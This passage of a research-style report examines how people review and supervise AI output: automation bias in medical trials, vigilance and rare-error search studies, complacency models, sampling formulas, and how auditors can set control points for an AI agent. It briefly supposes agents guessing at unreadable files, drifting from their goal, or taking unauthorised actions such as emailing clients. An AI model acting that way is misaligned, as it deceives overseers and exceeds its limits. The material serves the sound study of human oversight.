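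Agarwal and colleagues conclude that, unless radiologists can learn to combine the AI's predictions with their own readings better, most cases should go to a radiologist alone or to the AI alone. Their conclusion applies to a tool that gives only probabilities based on an image. A written draft mixes facts, reasons and conclusions, so a reviewer may find it even harder to tell which parts give them new information.

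The influence of the AI's prediction also seems to fade. At least two weeks after seeing the prediction for an X-ray, some radiologists read the same X-ray again without it, and their estimates were no longer closer to the AI's.

Huang, Schmacker and Ullrich (2026), in *AI Adoption by Human Experts*, tested whether experts are reluctant to use advice because it comes from AI. They surveyed 372 primary care physicians in Denmark. Each read six descriptions of patients who might have a urinary tract infection, estimated the probability of infection, saw a test result and estimated again. Some physicians saw a result from a dipstick, a familiar urine test, and others saw one from a hypothetical AI tool. Both tests had the same stated accuracy, giving a positive result for 80% of infected patients and a negative one for 60% of uninfected patients.

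A dipstick result moved the physicians' estimates by 18.5 percentage points on average, and an AI result moved them 7.6 points (41%) less. Huang and colleagues found that about a third of the physicians largely ignored the AI tool, changing their estimates by less than three points in most cases. Only 6.7% largely ignored the dipstick.

Even the physicians who used the AI tool gave its negative results too little weight. With this accuracy, a positive result doubles the odds of infection and a negative one cuts them to a third. A physician who estimates a 50% chance of infection should therefore raise it to 67% after a positive result and lower it to 25% after a negative one. Physicians allowed for the larger effect of a negative result with the dipstick but not with the AI tool, so they were more likely to prescribe antibiotics after a negative AI result than after a negative dipstick.

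In three more cases, the physicians saw both results. The researchers told some of them that the AI tool had already taken the dipstick result into account, so the dipstick added no information. These physicians still changed their estimates about as much as those who believed the results were independent. The radiologists made the same error, but here the researchers had explained the overlap.

When explaining their decisions, physicians who ignored the tool tended to mention general distrust or a lack of transparency, while those who used it mentioned its accuracy or the extra data behind it. Nobody mentioned liability. The physicians who ignored the tool worked in clinics that use less technology, but their prescribing was not noticeably better or worse.

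Some of this caution would be sensible outside an experiment, because physicians have years of experience with dipsticks but only the researchers' word that a hypothetical AI tool is accurate. The physicians may also have anchored on their own estimates, which they wrote down before seeing the test result. Both groups wrote down an estimate first, so this cannot explain the gap between the two tests, but it may be one reason the AI tool had less influence here than GPT-4o had in Pakistan.

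### A trial in working hospitals

Tao, Zhou and colleagues (2026), in *An LLM chatbot to facilitate primary-to-specialist care transitions*, looked for copying among physicians treating real patients. The trial involved 111 specialists at two hospitals in western China and 2,069 participants, mostly patients and some carers. Before seeing the specialist, about two thirds of participants spent three to four minutes with a chatbot, which asked about the problem and wrote the specialist a report with a preliminary diagnosis and suggested tests. For the rest, the specialist received only the patient's age and sex.

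If specialists had been adopting the chatbot's assessments, their notes should have differed from notes written without it. The researchers trained a classifier to tell the two apart, but it did little better than chance. They also found no significant differences in history-taking, physical examination, diagnosis, test ordering or treatment plans. They called these results "compelling evidence against the direct adoption" of the chatbot's content.

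The finding is reassuring about wholesale copying but less informative about errors. If the chatbot usually suggests what a specialist would have written anyway, copying can't be detected in the notes as a whole. The cases that matter are the few in which the chatbot was wrong, and a comparison of all the notes could easily miss them.

In a separate comparison, the chatbot's diagnosis substantially agreed with the specialist's in 66.7% of cases. Most of the remaining notes left the diagnosis blank, and across the areas compared, the two clearly disagreed in only 2.8% to 5.7% of cases. They therefore agreed more than 90% of the time when there was something to compare. This could mean that the chatbot was good or that the specialists went along with a mediocre one.

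The specialists also spent only about 15 seconds on each report. That may be too little time for a suggestion to influence them, or only enough to read the diagnosis. Of the 72 specialists who found the chatbot useful for decisions, 63 named its preliminary diagnoses among its most valuable features, so the suggestions probably had some influence.

### How people can trust AI too much and too little

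An average can hide opposite habits among physicians in how they use AI advice. In the Danish survey, one physician in three barely reacted to the AI tool while others used it. Among Agarwal's radiologists, 48% became more accurate with AI and the rest did not. If a hospital has some physicians who follow bad advice and others who ignore good advice, training everyone to be more sceptical would help only the first group.

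The same reviewer can trust an AI too much on some answers and too little on others. Suppose an AI system answers 100 questions and gets 90 right, and a reviewer accepts 90 of the answers. The acceptance rate matches the AI's accuracy, but if the reviewer can't tell right answers from wrong ones, about 9 of the accepted answers will be wrong and about 9 of the 10 rejected answers will be right. Accepting more or fewer answers reduces one kind of mistake but increases the other. To reduce both, the reviewer has to get better at telling right answers from wrong ones.

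The Pakistani trial used planted errors, so it could mainly reveal too much trust in the AI. In the Danish survey, physicians received useful information and often didn't use it, so too little trust was easier to find. Neither result shows that physicians in general trust AI too much or too little.

The form of the advice may also matter. The Danish physicians saw a positive or negative result, and the radiologists saw a probability. A language model gives a diagnosis in confident prose, often with reasons, and it seems plausible that people find this harder to resist. Sánchez considers this a reasonable concern but found no study that tested it directly.

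### What happens when people and AI work together

*When Are Combinations of Humans and AI Useful?* (Vaccaro, Almaatouq and Malone, 2024) is the largest early summary of this research. It combined 370 results from 106 experiments published between January 2020 and June 2023, nearly all of them before large language models came into wide use. It expressed the effects in standard deviations so that different tasks could be compared. People working with AI scored 0.64 higher than people alone, but 0.23 lower than whichever did better alone, the person or the AI.

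When people were better than the AI at the task, combining the two beat either alone, by 0.46, but when the AI was better, adding a person made the result worse than the AI alone, by 0.54. In more than 95% of the systems, the person made the final decision after seeing the AI's input, roughly as a reviewer does.

Two tasks from a single study illustrate the pattern. The AI system was right 73% of the time in both.

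| Task | People alone | AI alone | People with AI |
|---|---|---|---|
| Identifying birds in photographs | 81% | 73% | 90% |
| Spotting fake hotel reviews | 55% | 73% | 69% |

Vaccaro and colleagues suggest that people who are good at a task are also good at knowing when to trust their own answer. People who spotted fake reviews only slightly more often than chance had little basis for overruling the AI, and they often did so wrongly. The experiments did not test this hypothesis, but it fits the reviewer in the example of 100 answers.

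About 85% of the results came from tasks where people chose from fixed options. In the few tasks where people created something, such as a text or an image, people and AI together did slightly better than either alone, though the gain could be due to chance. Reviewing an AI draft involves both choosing and creating, since the reviewer decides whether to accept the draft and may also rewrite it.

Vaccaro and colleagues found no overall loss or gain when they looked only at studies from 2022 and 2023, as *Confirmation bias* (2025) points out. But their follow-up, *AutoAnalysis* (2026), which covers more recent work with generative AI, found the old pattern again. People with AI beat people alone by 0.53 but fell short of the better of people alone and AI alone by 0.35. The first comparison rests on 1,955 results and the second on only 171, because few experiments also measured the AI working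 alone. Without that measurement, an experiment can show that AI helps people, but not whether a human check improves on the AI's own answer.

The losses may be partly because participants rarely found out when they were wrong. *Human learning is an understudied but promising lever for boosting human–AI synergy* reanalysed all 74 papers behind the 2024 summary and found that most experiments gave people little chance to learn. Results were somewhat better in experiments that told people the outcomes. AI explanations were associated with gains when people also received this feedback and with losses when they did not, perhaps because people need to see some convincing explanations turn out wrong before they can use explanations to judge accuracy. These comparisons are between different experiments, so other differences between the experiments may explain the results.

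*Quantifying Human-AI Synergy* (2026) is more encouraging. People working alone answered 55.5% of its questions correctly. Working with a small Llama model raised their performance by 16 percentage points on average, and working with GPT-4o by 24. People working with GPT-4o also did better than GPT-4o alone. They improved even on questions the AI could not solve by itself, so they can't have just been copying its answers.

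### What planted errors cannot show about ordinary practice

Researchers plant errors because real ones are too rare and too varied to study in a short session. This method can show that a wrong answer can mislead qualified people, but not how often that happens at work, because the researchers decide how often the AI is wrong. In the Pakistani trial, half of the advice in one group was wrong, and in Goulas's experiment all of it was.

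How often a tool is wrong determines whether it does more harm than good. Suppose right advice raises a physician's score on a case by 5 points compared with working alone, and wrong advice lowers it by 20. The tool then helps on average if it is wrong in fewer than one case in five. In a trial designed to make it wrong in half the cases, it would lower the average score. In a clinic where it is wrong in one case in fifty, it would raise the average, though the patient in that one case would still be worse off.

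Planted errors may also differ from the errors real systems make. Researchers choose errors that are clearly wrong and clinically important so that they can score the answers. A real system's errors probably cluster in difficult or unusual cases, where the physician is also more likely to be wrong, so a reviewer might catch fewer of them than of errors inserted into routine cases. On the other hand, a physician at work can examine the patient, ask a colleague or wait for a test result, and other staff may catch the error later. People also behave differently when a mistake could hurt someone. The Greek teachers, for example, were marking an invented exercise, and the researchers gave €0.50 to charity for each completed survey.

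Simpler tools have been studied in ordinary practice. *Black Box Warning* describes a study of software that reads electrocardiograms (recordings of the heart's electrical activity). When the software wrongly diagnosed atrial fibrillation, an irregular heartbeat, clinicians accepted the diagnosis in about a quarter of cases, and about 10% led to unnecessary drugs to control the heart's rhythm or prevent blood clots. Researchers did not set the number of wrong diagnoses, and clinicians rejected most of them. But a physician can check an electrocardiogram by looking at the tracing, which usually takes far less time than checking a written report against its sources.

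## Why attention falls when errors are rare

In most of the experiments with planted errors, at least a fifth of the AI's answers were wrong. Professionals usually work with tools that are wrong less often, and people tend to catch a smaller share of errors when there are few to find.

A lawyer checking AI-written contract summaries might miss a wrong date for several reasons. The lawyer's attention may have worn down by the fourth hour. Wrong dates may be so rare that the lawyer stops looking for them soon after opening each file. Or the tool may have been right so consistently that the lawyer now spends most of the afternoon on other work. The first two reasons also apply to people who check human work, but the third depends on having a machine to rely on.

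### Attention over a long watch

During the Second World War, the Royal Air Force asked the psychologist Norman Mackworth to study radar operators, who spent hours watching a screen for faint, occasional signals. Mackworth built a test in which a pointer moved around a blank dial in small, regular steps and occasionally made a double jump. Participants watched it for two hours and had to report each double jump. Their accuracy fell by about 10% in the first half hour and then declined more slowly. According to Noyes, shorter sessions, breaks and feedback helped, as did amphetamines in the short term.

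*Use-inspired basic research in medical image perception* distinguishes watching for fleeting signals from screening images, which stay in view until the expert moves on. Mackworth's double jumps were fleeting, so his result applies best to someone watching an AI agent at work, where a wrong step can scroll past. A finished AI draft stays on the page, so a tired reviewer can at least take a break and read it again.

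### Looking for something that is hardly ever there

In *Rare Items Often Missed in Visual Searches* (2005), Jeremy Wolfe, Todd Horowitz and Naomi Kenner showed people pictures of overlapping objects, similar to luggage X-rays, and asked whether each contained a tool. They varied how often a tool appeared.

| Pictures that contained a tool | Tools missed |
|---|---|
| 50% | 7% |
| 10% | 16% |
| 1% | 30% |

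When tools were rare, people stopped searching sooner, often before they would normally have found one. *Using Eye Movements to Understand how Security Screeners Search for Threats* describes later eye-tracking studies in which searchers looked at fewer objects in each picture as targets became rarer. *The low-prevalence effect vs. prevalence induced concept change* (Cox, 2026) points out that people also become more reluctant to say a target is present, so they miss more targets and raise fewer false alarms.

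Some misses are accidental wrong answers. When people searching simpler pictures could take back their last answer, they corrected many of their misses, but later experiments with harder pictures found that many remained. *Visual Search of Experts in Medical Image Reading* found no effect of rarity, even among novices, possibly because its task was fairly easy. But *Reducing the low-prevalence effect with probe trials* reports that trained radiologists, airport security officers and drivers looking out for hazards have all shown the effect.

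Frequent errors of one kind don't seem to keep people alert to rare errors of another. *Super Rare Items Are Most Likely to Be Missed*, from the Association for Psychological Science, describes an airport screening game in which players looked for 78 illegal items. Thirty of these appeared less than 0.15% of the time, and players spotted them only 27% of the time, compared with 92% for items that appeared more than 1% of the time. Similarly, a lawyer who corrects clumsy wording in every second summary might still miss the one summary that ignores an amendment.

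Warning people that targets are rare does not solve the problem either. In *Managing Cognitive Bias in Human Labeling Operations for Rare-Event AI*, Epping, Caplin and colleagues (2026) analysed an experiment in which students classified images of white blood cells as cancerous or not. The students had practised with feedback and knew the proportion of cancerous cells before each block of images. When that proportion was 10%, they missed an average of 51.1% of the cancerous cells.

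Taking a majority vote among several students led to even more missed cancerous cells. If each person is more likely than not to miss a cancerous cell, most of a group will usually miss it too. The spreadsheet inspectors in Panko's study did better in groups than alone because an error went on the list if even one member found it. A group that reviews AI drafts for rare errors should therefore follow up any member's doubt, even though this will produce more false alarms.

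All of these experiments used pictures, so their percentages don't carry over to legal memos or audit papers. But giving up early seems just as possible with text, and it should matter most for subtle errors, which take the longest to find.

### Checking a steadily reliable machine

Parasuraman, Molloy and Singh (1993), in *Performance consequences of automation-induced 'complacency'*, had 40 people fly a simulated aircraft on a computer for four 30-minute sessions. Participants steered and managed the fuel by hand while an automated system dealt with malfunctions. It missed some, and participants had to catch those themselves. For some participants, the system handled a constant share of malfunctions, either 56% or 88%. For others, it alternated between the two levels every ten minutes.

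People caught 82% of the malfunctions that the automation missed when its reliability varied, and 33% when its reliability stayed constant. The gap appeared after about 20 minutes.

The length of the watch can't explain this, since both groups worked equally long. Rarity is also unlikely to be the main reason, because some people in the constant group had automation that missed nearly half of all malfunctions. But its performance never changed, and a change might have drawn their attention back.

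The effect disappeared when people had nothing to do except monitor the system. They then caught failures very efficiently, however reliable the system was. In an earlier simulation of air traffic control, people who had a computer's help spotting conflicts between aircraft also showed no loss of alertness or detection. A professional who reads AI drafts between phone calls and other deadlines is at greater risk of missing errors than one who only reviews.

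In their research review *Complacency and Bias in Human Use of Automation* (2010), Parasuraman and Dietrich Manzey concluded that complacency occurs when other tasks compete for a person's attention. Both complacency and automation bias affected experts as well as beginners. Practice alone did not remove complacency, and neither training nor instructions prevented automation bias. These findings suggest that the reminder to "check carefully" that accompanies many AI tools may do little, but changes to the work itself, such as giving reviewers fewer competing tasks, might still help.

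Dell'Acqua looked for the same problem among professional recruiters in *Falling Asleep at the Wheel*. According to HBS AI Institute's *Is AI Making Your Team Lazy?*, 181 recruiters each assessed 44 résumés for a software engineering job. Some had no AI help, and others had an AI system that was about 75%, 85% or 99% accurate. The recruiters knew the quality of their system. Those with the 75% system did better than those with the 85% system because they spent longer on each application and learned where the AI was weak. Those with the better system worked faster and relied on it more.

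Recent work on generative AI provides less direct evidence of the same effect. In *Looks Fine to Me* (2026), users of AI agents told interviewers that they checked less when the stakes were low, time was short or they felt confident in the AI. Many did so deliberately, but some seemed to have stopped checking without noticing at the time. In the Tech Policy Press article *AI Efficiency Can Undermine Accountability Even With Humans in the Loop*, a researcher reports that people relied more over time on systems that gave direct answers, and then became worse at detecting even obvious errors.

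Banks have begun to worry about this too. In a survey of 230 US bank professionals, reported in American Banker's *Another potential AI problem*, 34% chose automation bias as the greatest human risk to their AI safety framework, making it the most common answer. One bank's chief innovation officer said the worry used to be hallucinations, but the output is now so good that people don't verify it as they should. The survey didn't measure how many errors people missed, unlike the flight simulation, in which researchers controlled the reliability and counted the misses.

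### When checking less is reasonable

Neville Moray and Toshiyuki Inagaki objected in 2000 that experiments like the flight simulation do not prove that operators are complacent. They complained that the label is used "to blame the operator for failure to detect signals", as quoted in Aerossurance's *Complacency*.

One argument about complacency starts from the fact that a person with several tasks can't watch all of them at once. The best rate at which to check any one task depends on how often it goes wrong, how much harm a missed failure does, and what the person neglects in order to check. Even someone who checks at the best rate will sometimes be looking elsewhere when a failure occurs, so a missed failure is not evidence of complacency. To show complacency, a researcher has to work out the best rate, measure how often people check, and find that they check less often than that.

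Lijo (2026), in *Counting the Bandages*, works out such a best rate for AI drafts. In Lijo's model, the reviewer chooses how many minutes to spend on each draft so as to keep the total cost in time as low as possible, including time that other people lose later to missed errors. Each draft has at most one error that matters, and the chance of not having found it shrinks steadily with every minute of checking. The best checking time is then:

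**checking time = k × ln(p / p\*), where p\* = k / (c − r)**

Here *p* is the error prevalence, *k* is the average time it takes to find an error that is there, *r* is the time to repair it, and *c* is the time it costs if nobody finds it. If *p* is below the threshold *p\**, the best checking time is zero. Lijo's example uses 5 minutes to find an error, 10 to repair it and 600 to deal with one that gets through, which puts the threshold at about 0.85%. The formula then gives these results:

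| Errors before checking | Best checking time per draft | Detection rate | Errors after checking |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8% | 11.2 minutes | 89% | 0.85% |
| 2% | 4.3 minutes | 58% | 0.85% |
| 0.5% | None | 0% | 0.5% |

The reviewer's detection rate falls from 89% to 58% and then to zero, even though they make the best possible choice each time. The residual error rate stays at 0.85% as long as checking is worthwhile, because the reviewer always stops when another minute of checking isn't worth the time. In this model, improvements in the AI system only make the work faster until nobody needs to check it, and after that they make it more accurate.

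This changes how to read the experiments. The students who classified blood cells knew that only one cell in ten was cancerous, so a doubtful cell was probably healthy, and calling it healthy was often the best guess. This is a sensible way to get the most answers right, but a poor policy for a cancer clinic, where a miss does far more harm than a false alarm. People who stopped searching Wolfe's pictures early also saved time on the 99 in 100 that contained no tool.

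Complacency may not explain the flight simulation results. *A Sampling Model to Ascertain Automation-Induced Complacency in Multi-Task Environments* calculated the best way to divide attention in this kind of simulation and compared it with earlier data. People with constant, highly reliable automation monitored it less efficiently than they could have, but they became more efficient over time. Growing complacency should have made them less efficient.

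However, the best strategy in the model was the same regardless of how reliable the automation was. In Parasuraman's experiment, one group caught 82% of the malfunctions that the automation missed, and the other caught 33%. By that standard, at least one group was probably watching too little or too much, but the detection rates alone aren't enough to tell which.

Checking less can also be reasonable for the reviewer but bad for others, because checking takes the reviewer's time while a missed error usually harms a client or patient. *Queue & AI* (2026) models reviewers with a growing backlog. As their time becomes scarcer, they require a stronger sign of trouble before they check an output, even if more outputs now deserve a close look. The model produces this result without assuming that reviewers are biased or bored.

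An employer might try to correct this by paying for accuracy, but this becomes more expensive as AI improves. If a reviewer receives a bonus for each correct output, careful checking earns an extra bonus only when the AI was wrong. When errors fall from 8% to 2%, the bonus must be four times as large to make the same effort worthwhile. Yin, Su and Li (2026) proved in *Overcoming the Incentive Collapse Paradox* that if payment is based only on the accuracy of the outputs, the pay needed to sustain a given effort grows without limit as errors become rarer. They propose planting some errors and paying reviewers to catch those.

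Hamsa Bastani and Gérard Cachon, whose earlier result Yin and colleagues extended, concluded that an organisation may rationally prefer a less reliable AI system because it keeps reviewers engaged (Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative, *When Better AI Makes Oversight Harder*).

### What happens to the total number of errors

Finished work can improve even when reviewers catch a smaller share of the errors. In the earlier example of 1,000 drafts, 8% contained an error and the reviewer caught 35% of them, about the rate in Biro's experiment with physicians. Suppose a better model cuts the errors to 2%, and the reviewer pays less attention and catches only 15%. The number of flawed drafts that get past review would still fall from 52 to 17.

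| Per 1,000 outputs | Errors made | Errors caught | Errors left |
|---|---|---|---|
| Older model, with review | 80 | 28 | 52 (5.2%) |
| Better model, with review | 20 | 3 | 17 (1.7%) |
| Better model, no review | 20 | 0 | 20 (2.0%) |

The share of errors the reviewer catches falls by more than half, but the work contains about a third as many errors. Even without review, the better model's work has fewer errors than the older model's work had after review. Yamada's translation students showed the same pattern when the software improved.

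The drop from 35% to 15% is not necessarily a lapse, either. If leaving errors in 5.2% of outputs was a sensible balance of time and risk with the older model, a reviewer making the same trade-off has no good reason to check outputs when only 2% are wrong.

Review also finds fewer errors for the time it takes. If the reviewer still spends ten minutes on each output, finding one error takes about 6 hours with the older model and 56 hours with the better one. That may be worth the time for a drug dose but not for a meeting summary. The Wharton AI & Analytics Initiative's *Why Adding a Human Doesn’t Automatically Make AI Better* reports that Alex Moehring, one of the researchers in the chest X-ray study, suggests fully automating decisions where the AI's confidence is high and saving human attention for harder cases.

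Review can do net harm at this stage. If the reviewer raised as many false alarms as in the earlier example, needless corrections would add about five errors per 1,000 outputs, while the reviewer would remove only three. The harm may be smaller in practice, because people also seem to raise fewer false alarms when errors are rare.

A less visible problem is that reviewers can misjudge how much the AI has improved. In the example, the true error rate falls to a quarter of what it was, but the errors the reviewer finds fall from 28 to 3 per 1,000, which looks like a ninefold improvement. A reviewer who judges the tool by the errors they find will think it is wrong 0.3% of the time, when the true rate is 2%. If the reviewer then stops checking, they find no more errors and the tool seems perfect.

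Lijo tested the effect of such a mistaken belief on an AI reviewer instead of people. The AI reviewed short briefs, each containing nine figures from company filings. When Lijo told it that the drafts were wrong a tenth as often as they really were, it checked seven fewer figures per brief and passed a wrong figure in 22.5% of the briefs, compared with none when it was told the true rate. People may respond differently to a false error rate.

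Finding out the true error rate takes a lot of work. To be 95% confident that it is below Lijo's threshold of 0.85%, someone has to check 352 drafts of the same kind thoroughly and find no errors. A reviewer who catches 15% of errors would learn much less from finding none in 352 drafts.

### When fewer errors can do more harm

This arithmetic is less reassuring when the original review was good. Cutting errors from 8% to 2% removes three quarters of them, so the better model without review leaves fewer errors than the older one with review only if the reviewer caught less than 75%. The transcriptionists who corrected dictated medical notes cut clinically significant errors by 91%. Better software without their review would leave fewer of these errors only if it made less than a tenth as many as the old software. A hospital or law firm whose review works well therefore has much more to lose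 by letting it decline.

The arithmetic also treats all errors as equally harmful. The older model left 52 errors per 1,000 outputs and the better one leaves 17, so total harm rises if the remaining errors are, on average, more than about three times as harmful. That could happen if the better model no longer misspells names but still overlooks contract amendments. A model might instead stop making its most dangerous mistakes and keep making trivial ones, so an organisation has to record what kinds of error get through as well as how many.

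Cheaper drafts can also lead people to produce more of them. Once the organisation produces more than about 3.06 times as many outputs as before, it lets through more errors than it used to, despite the lower error rate. *Flow-by-Flow* (2026) makes a similar point about AI-written medical summaries: errors can be rare enough to go unnoticed in any one summary and still add up across many.

The remaining errors may also all be alike. When several people summarise 1,000 contracts and get 20 dates wrong, the mistakes will probably have several causes. If one AI system summarises them all and gets 20 dates wrong because it ignores every amendment, the mistakes have a single cause. A company whose contracts are mostly amended could then have nearly all its deadlines wrong, even though the system is right 98% of the time across all its users.

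When errors are identical, finding one can expose the rest. If a reviewer had an independent 15% chance of catching each of 20 wrong dates, the chance of missing all of them would be only about 4%. But the reviewer's misses may also share a cause. A reviewer who opens only the clause that each summary cites will miss every amendment, however many dates are wrong.

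## What supervising an AI system involves

If a reviewer opens only the cited clause, the supervisor can tell them to open the amendments as well, and can make sure the AI system has read the amendments before it writes any dates. This requires decisions before, during and after the work, and the supervisor needs to know different things for each.

### Supervisory control

The engineer Thomas Sheridan described this kind of work decades before language models existed. He called it supervisory control and applied the term to people who run machines through a computer, such as pilots, operators of nuclear and chemical plants, and programmers of industrial robots. In *Research and Modeling of Supervisory Control Behavior*, Sheridan and Hennessy define it as initiating, monitoring and adjusting processes that otherwise run automatically.

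Sheridan divided the supervisor's job into five functions. The supervisor plans what the machine should do, teaches it by giving instructions, monitors it, intervenes when something goes wrong, and learns from the result. According to Sheridan's *Human Supervisory Control of Automation*, the supervisor usually plans and learns away from the running process, but monitors it while it runs.

These functions also apply to supervising an AI agent that prepares professional work, but monitoring is harder. Instruments in a chemical plant measure temperature and pressure, and the operator knows the safe range. No instrument measures whether an agent has understood a contract, so the supervisor has to ask for intermediate results and check some of them.

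Suppose an auditor wants to know whether a company that sells laboratory equipment recorded the revenue from its 500 sales contracts in the right year. An agent tests the contracts, whereas the tool in the FRC's contract example only chose which ones an auditor would test. The agent opens each contract, finds the price and what the company promised to deliver, compares these with the accounts, and concludes that the revenue is right, wrong or unclear.

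### Deciding what to delegate

The auditor first decides which parts of the work the agent should do. Finding prices and delivery dates in a standard contract suits the agent because anyone can check the answers against the contract. Deciding whether an unusual contract contains one promise or several takes judgement, so the auditor might let the agent collect the terms but leave the conclusion to a person.

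LawFairy, an immigration law firm that delivers its services through AI, divides its work in a similar way. *Future of law* (Thomas, 2026) reports that the firm's software decides questions that depend on objective criteria in the immigration rules and flags others, such as whether an applicant is credible, for human input. Sönke Lund, a lawyer whom Thomas interviewed, warned that such a system may fail to recognise that a case falls under an exception its rules don't cover. The case would then be handled as routine, and nobody would know that it needed human review.

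To divide the work well, the auditor has to know before seeing any output where the exceptions are likely to be. They also need to know what this agent does badly and have the authority to keep work away from it, even if the budget was based on the agent doing that work.

### Specifying the task and its limits

An agent can follow its instructions perfectly and still do the wrong work. The FRC gives the example of a tool that evaluates a company's internal controls one by one and adds up the results. Nobody told it to look for weaknesses that several controls share, so it may rate the whole system too highly.

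The same could happen with the 500 contracts. If the company sold a customer a cheap machine and an expensive service plan in a single deal on the same day, accountants may have to treat the two contracts as one. An agent instructed to test each contract separately could get every price right and still miss that the two should be combined. The auditor has to know the accounting rule to instruct the agent to check for such contracts.

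Background material can also mislead an agent. In another of the FRC's examples, an auditor uploads last year's memo, which contains facts about the company that are no longer true. The supervisor therefore has to check the documents given to the agent, including those that were correct when they were written.

The instructions should also set limits. The auditor might let the agent read the contracts and accounts but not change them, and forbid it to email the client. The instructions should also specify what the agent does when it can't read a file, because without a rule it may skip the file or guess what it contains.

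During a long task, the instructions can also change after the auditor has written them. A language model can consider only a limited amount of text at once, so some agents repeatedly condense earlier material to make room. The FRC warns that the goal can drift as this happens. One remedy is to keep a fixed record of the goal and the work done so far, which the auditor can compare with the original instructions.

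### Where to put control points

The auditor could approve each of the agent's actions individually. At eight actions per contract, that would mean 4,000 requests, which would take 11 hours at ten seconds each. Ten seconds is enough to see that the agent is about to open a file, but not to judge whether it has read the file correctly.

A few well-chosen control points would take less time and reveal more:

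| When the agent stops | What the auditor examines | What this could reveal |
|---|---|---|
| After listing the documents for each customer | The list | Missing amendments and side letters |
| After testing 20 varied contracts | Each result next to its contract | An instruction that the agent has misread |
| When results leave the range the auditor expected | The contracts concerned | Unreadable scans, or a type of contract nobody planned for |
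| Before it contacts anyone or changes a record | The message or the change | An action that nobody could undo |

The FRC advises choosing control points according to the main risks in the output, how far a human could reduce them, and the harm if nobody does. It also recommends early review because later steps can magnify an error, and correcting it late may mean repeating all the work that followed. For example, if nobody notices a missing folder until the end, all 500 contracts could need testing again.

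The auditor needs to know what kinds of contract the company signs and include a few of each in the 20. If the auditor just takes the first 20 in the folder, they might all be standard sales from January, and the agent may do well on those and badly on everything else.

A person at a control point can also cause faulty output. The FRC gives the examples of an auditor who doesn't understand the task, lacks technical knowledge or shows automation bias. If the auditor approves an incomplete list of documents, the agent will continue using that list, which now appears to have human approval.

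### Watching progress and stepping in

Between control points, the auditor watches for figures that can show the run is going wrong, such as the number of unreadable files, the time spent per contract and the share of results marked unclear. These figures are of little use unless the auditor knows roughly what to expect. Suppose one customer in ten had a side letter last year, and the agent has found none after 200 contracts. An auditor who doesn't know last year's figure may take this as good news instead of checking whether the agent missed some letters.

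In this case, the company's sales staff had promised some customers that they could try a machine and owe nothing until the trial ended. The company does not earn the revenue from those sales just by delivering the machines. The promises are in side letters that the sales department keeps in its own folder, which the agent never received.

The auditor now has to decide whether to stop the whole run or only the affected part. The agent can probably continue to extract prices, but its conclusions about when the company earned the revenue are unreliable until it has the letters. To decide, the auditor needs to know which results depend on the missing letters. The auditor also needs a way to pause the agent without losing its finished work, because people may hesitate to stop a run if they would lose six hours of results.

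### Approving actions or interrupting them

The best evidence on how people supervise agents in practice comes from software. Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions, many of them in Claude Code, its coding agent. Users approve each action by default, but they can switch to automatic approval and interrupt Claude when necessary.

| | Newer users | Experienced users |
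|---|---|---|
| Sessions with full automatic approval | About 20% | Over 40% |
| Turns in which the user interrupts Claude | 5% | About 9% |

According to Anthropic, users change how they supervise Claude as they gain experience. New users inspect each action beforehand and so rarely have to interrupt, while experienced users let Claude work and step in when something needs redirecting. Anthropic concludes that effective oversight requires monitoring the work and being able to intervene when it matters, but not approving every action.

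The figures fit that explanation but don't establish that experienced users supervise better. Someone who approves each action can refuse a bad one without interrupting, so part of the rise from 5% to 9% may come from users interrupting actions they would otherwise have refused to approve. People who go on to use the tool hundreds of times may also have been more confident from the start. Most importantly, Anthropic did not measure how many of Claude's errors users caught. An interruption rate of 9% could be excellent if 10% of turns went wrong, or poor if 30% did.

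Users' reasons for interrupting suggest that at least some of them were monitoring the substance of the work. They most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions came because Claude was slow, stuck or doing too much, which a user can notice without understanding the work.

Inside Anthropic, Claude's success rate on users' hardest tasks doubled between August and December 2025, while human interventions fell from 5.4 to 3.3 per session. Better models probably explain some of both changes.

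People were less involved in more complex tasks. Among customers who built their own agents on Claude, 87% of actions on the simplest tasks had some form of human involvement, compared with 67% on highly complex ones. Anthropic suggests that step-by-step approval is impractical for tasks with many steps, and that experienced users may bring more of the complex tasks. Claude made these classifications itself, and Anthropic could not see whether a customer had someone check the result later.

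Half of the turns lasted less than about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% grew from under 25 minutes to over 45 minutes between October 2025 and January 2026. Newer agents can do much more in the same time than the ones in the study.

An auditor should be careful about copying the experienced programmers. A programmer can run the finished program, and a crash or failed test may reveal an error they missed while Claude was working. An auditor can't test a conclusion about a contract this way, so if they stop approving each action, the control points and the check of the results have to catch the errors that approval might have caught.

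### Checking a sample

Checking all 500 results at 12 minutes each would take 100 hours, so the auditor may prefer to check a sample. How much a clean sample proves depends on its size and on how good the checker is.

Let *p* be the error prevalence. The chance that one randomly chosen result is right is 1 − *p*, and the chance that *n* of them are all right is (1 − *p*) multiplied by itself *n* times. The chance that the sample contains at least one error is therefore:

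**1 − (1 − p)^n**

With 250 checks and an error in 1% of results, the chance of finding at least one error is 92%. But the formula holds only if the checker notices every error in the sample. If the detection rate is *d*, each check reveals an error with probability *pd*, and the chance of finding at least one becomes 1 − (1 − *pd*)^n. At a detection rate of 35%, about what the physicians in Biro's experiment managed, that chance falls from 92% to 58%.

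A similar calculation gives the highest error rate that is still plausible after a clean sample. Statisticians commonly use the rate at which a clean sample would occur only 5% of the time, which they call the upper 95% bound. Solving (1 − *p*)^n = 0.05 gives roughly *p* = 3/*n*. If the checker misses some errors, the bound is about 3/(*dn*).

| Results checked | Chance of finding an error if 1% are wrong: perfect checker | The same: checker who notices 35% | Upper bound after finding none: perfect checker | The same: checker who notices 35% |
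|---|---|---|---|---|
| 60 | 45% | 19% | 5% | 14% |
| 250 | 92% | 58% | 1.2% | 3.4% |

An auditor who notices 35% of errors and finds none in 250 results can rule out only error rates above about 3.4%, at 95% confidence, but may think the limit is 1.2%. If 1% of results are wrong, a perfect checker has a 92% chance of finding at least one error in 250 checks, and this auditor would need about 717 checks to have the same chance. Supervision therefore still depends on skill at review, however well the supervisor designs the process.

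These formulas apply when the sample is a small part of the whole, as when a firm checks 250 of the many thousands of contracts its agent tests in a year. Here, 250 checks cover half of the 500 contracts, so the chance of finding an error is somewhat higher than the formulas give. If five results are wrong, a perfect checker has a 97% chance of finding at least one, and a checker who catches 35% of the errors they review has a 62% chance. After finding one, the auditor would have to look for its cause, because there would be others to find.

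The sample has to be random for the arithmetic to work, and it has to include results the agent marked as right. An auditor who checks only the results marked wrong or unclear can find false alarms but not the errors that the agent missed.

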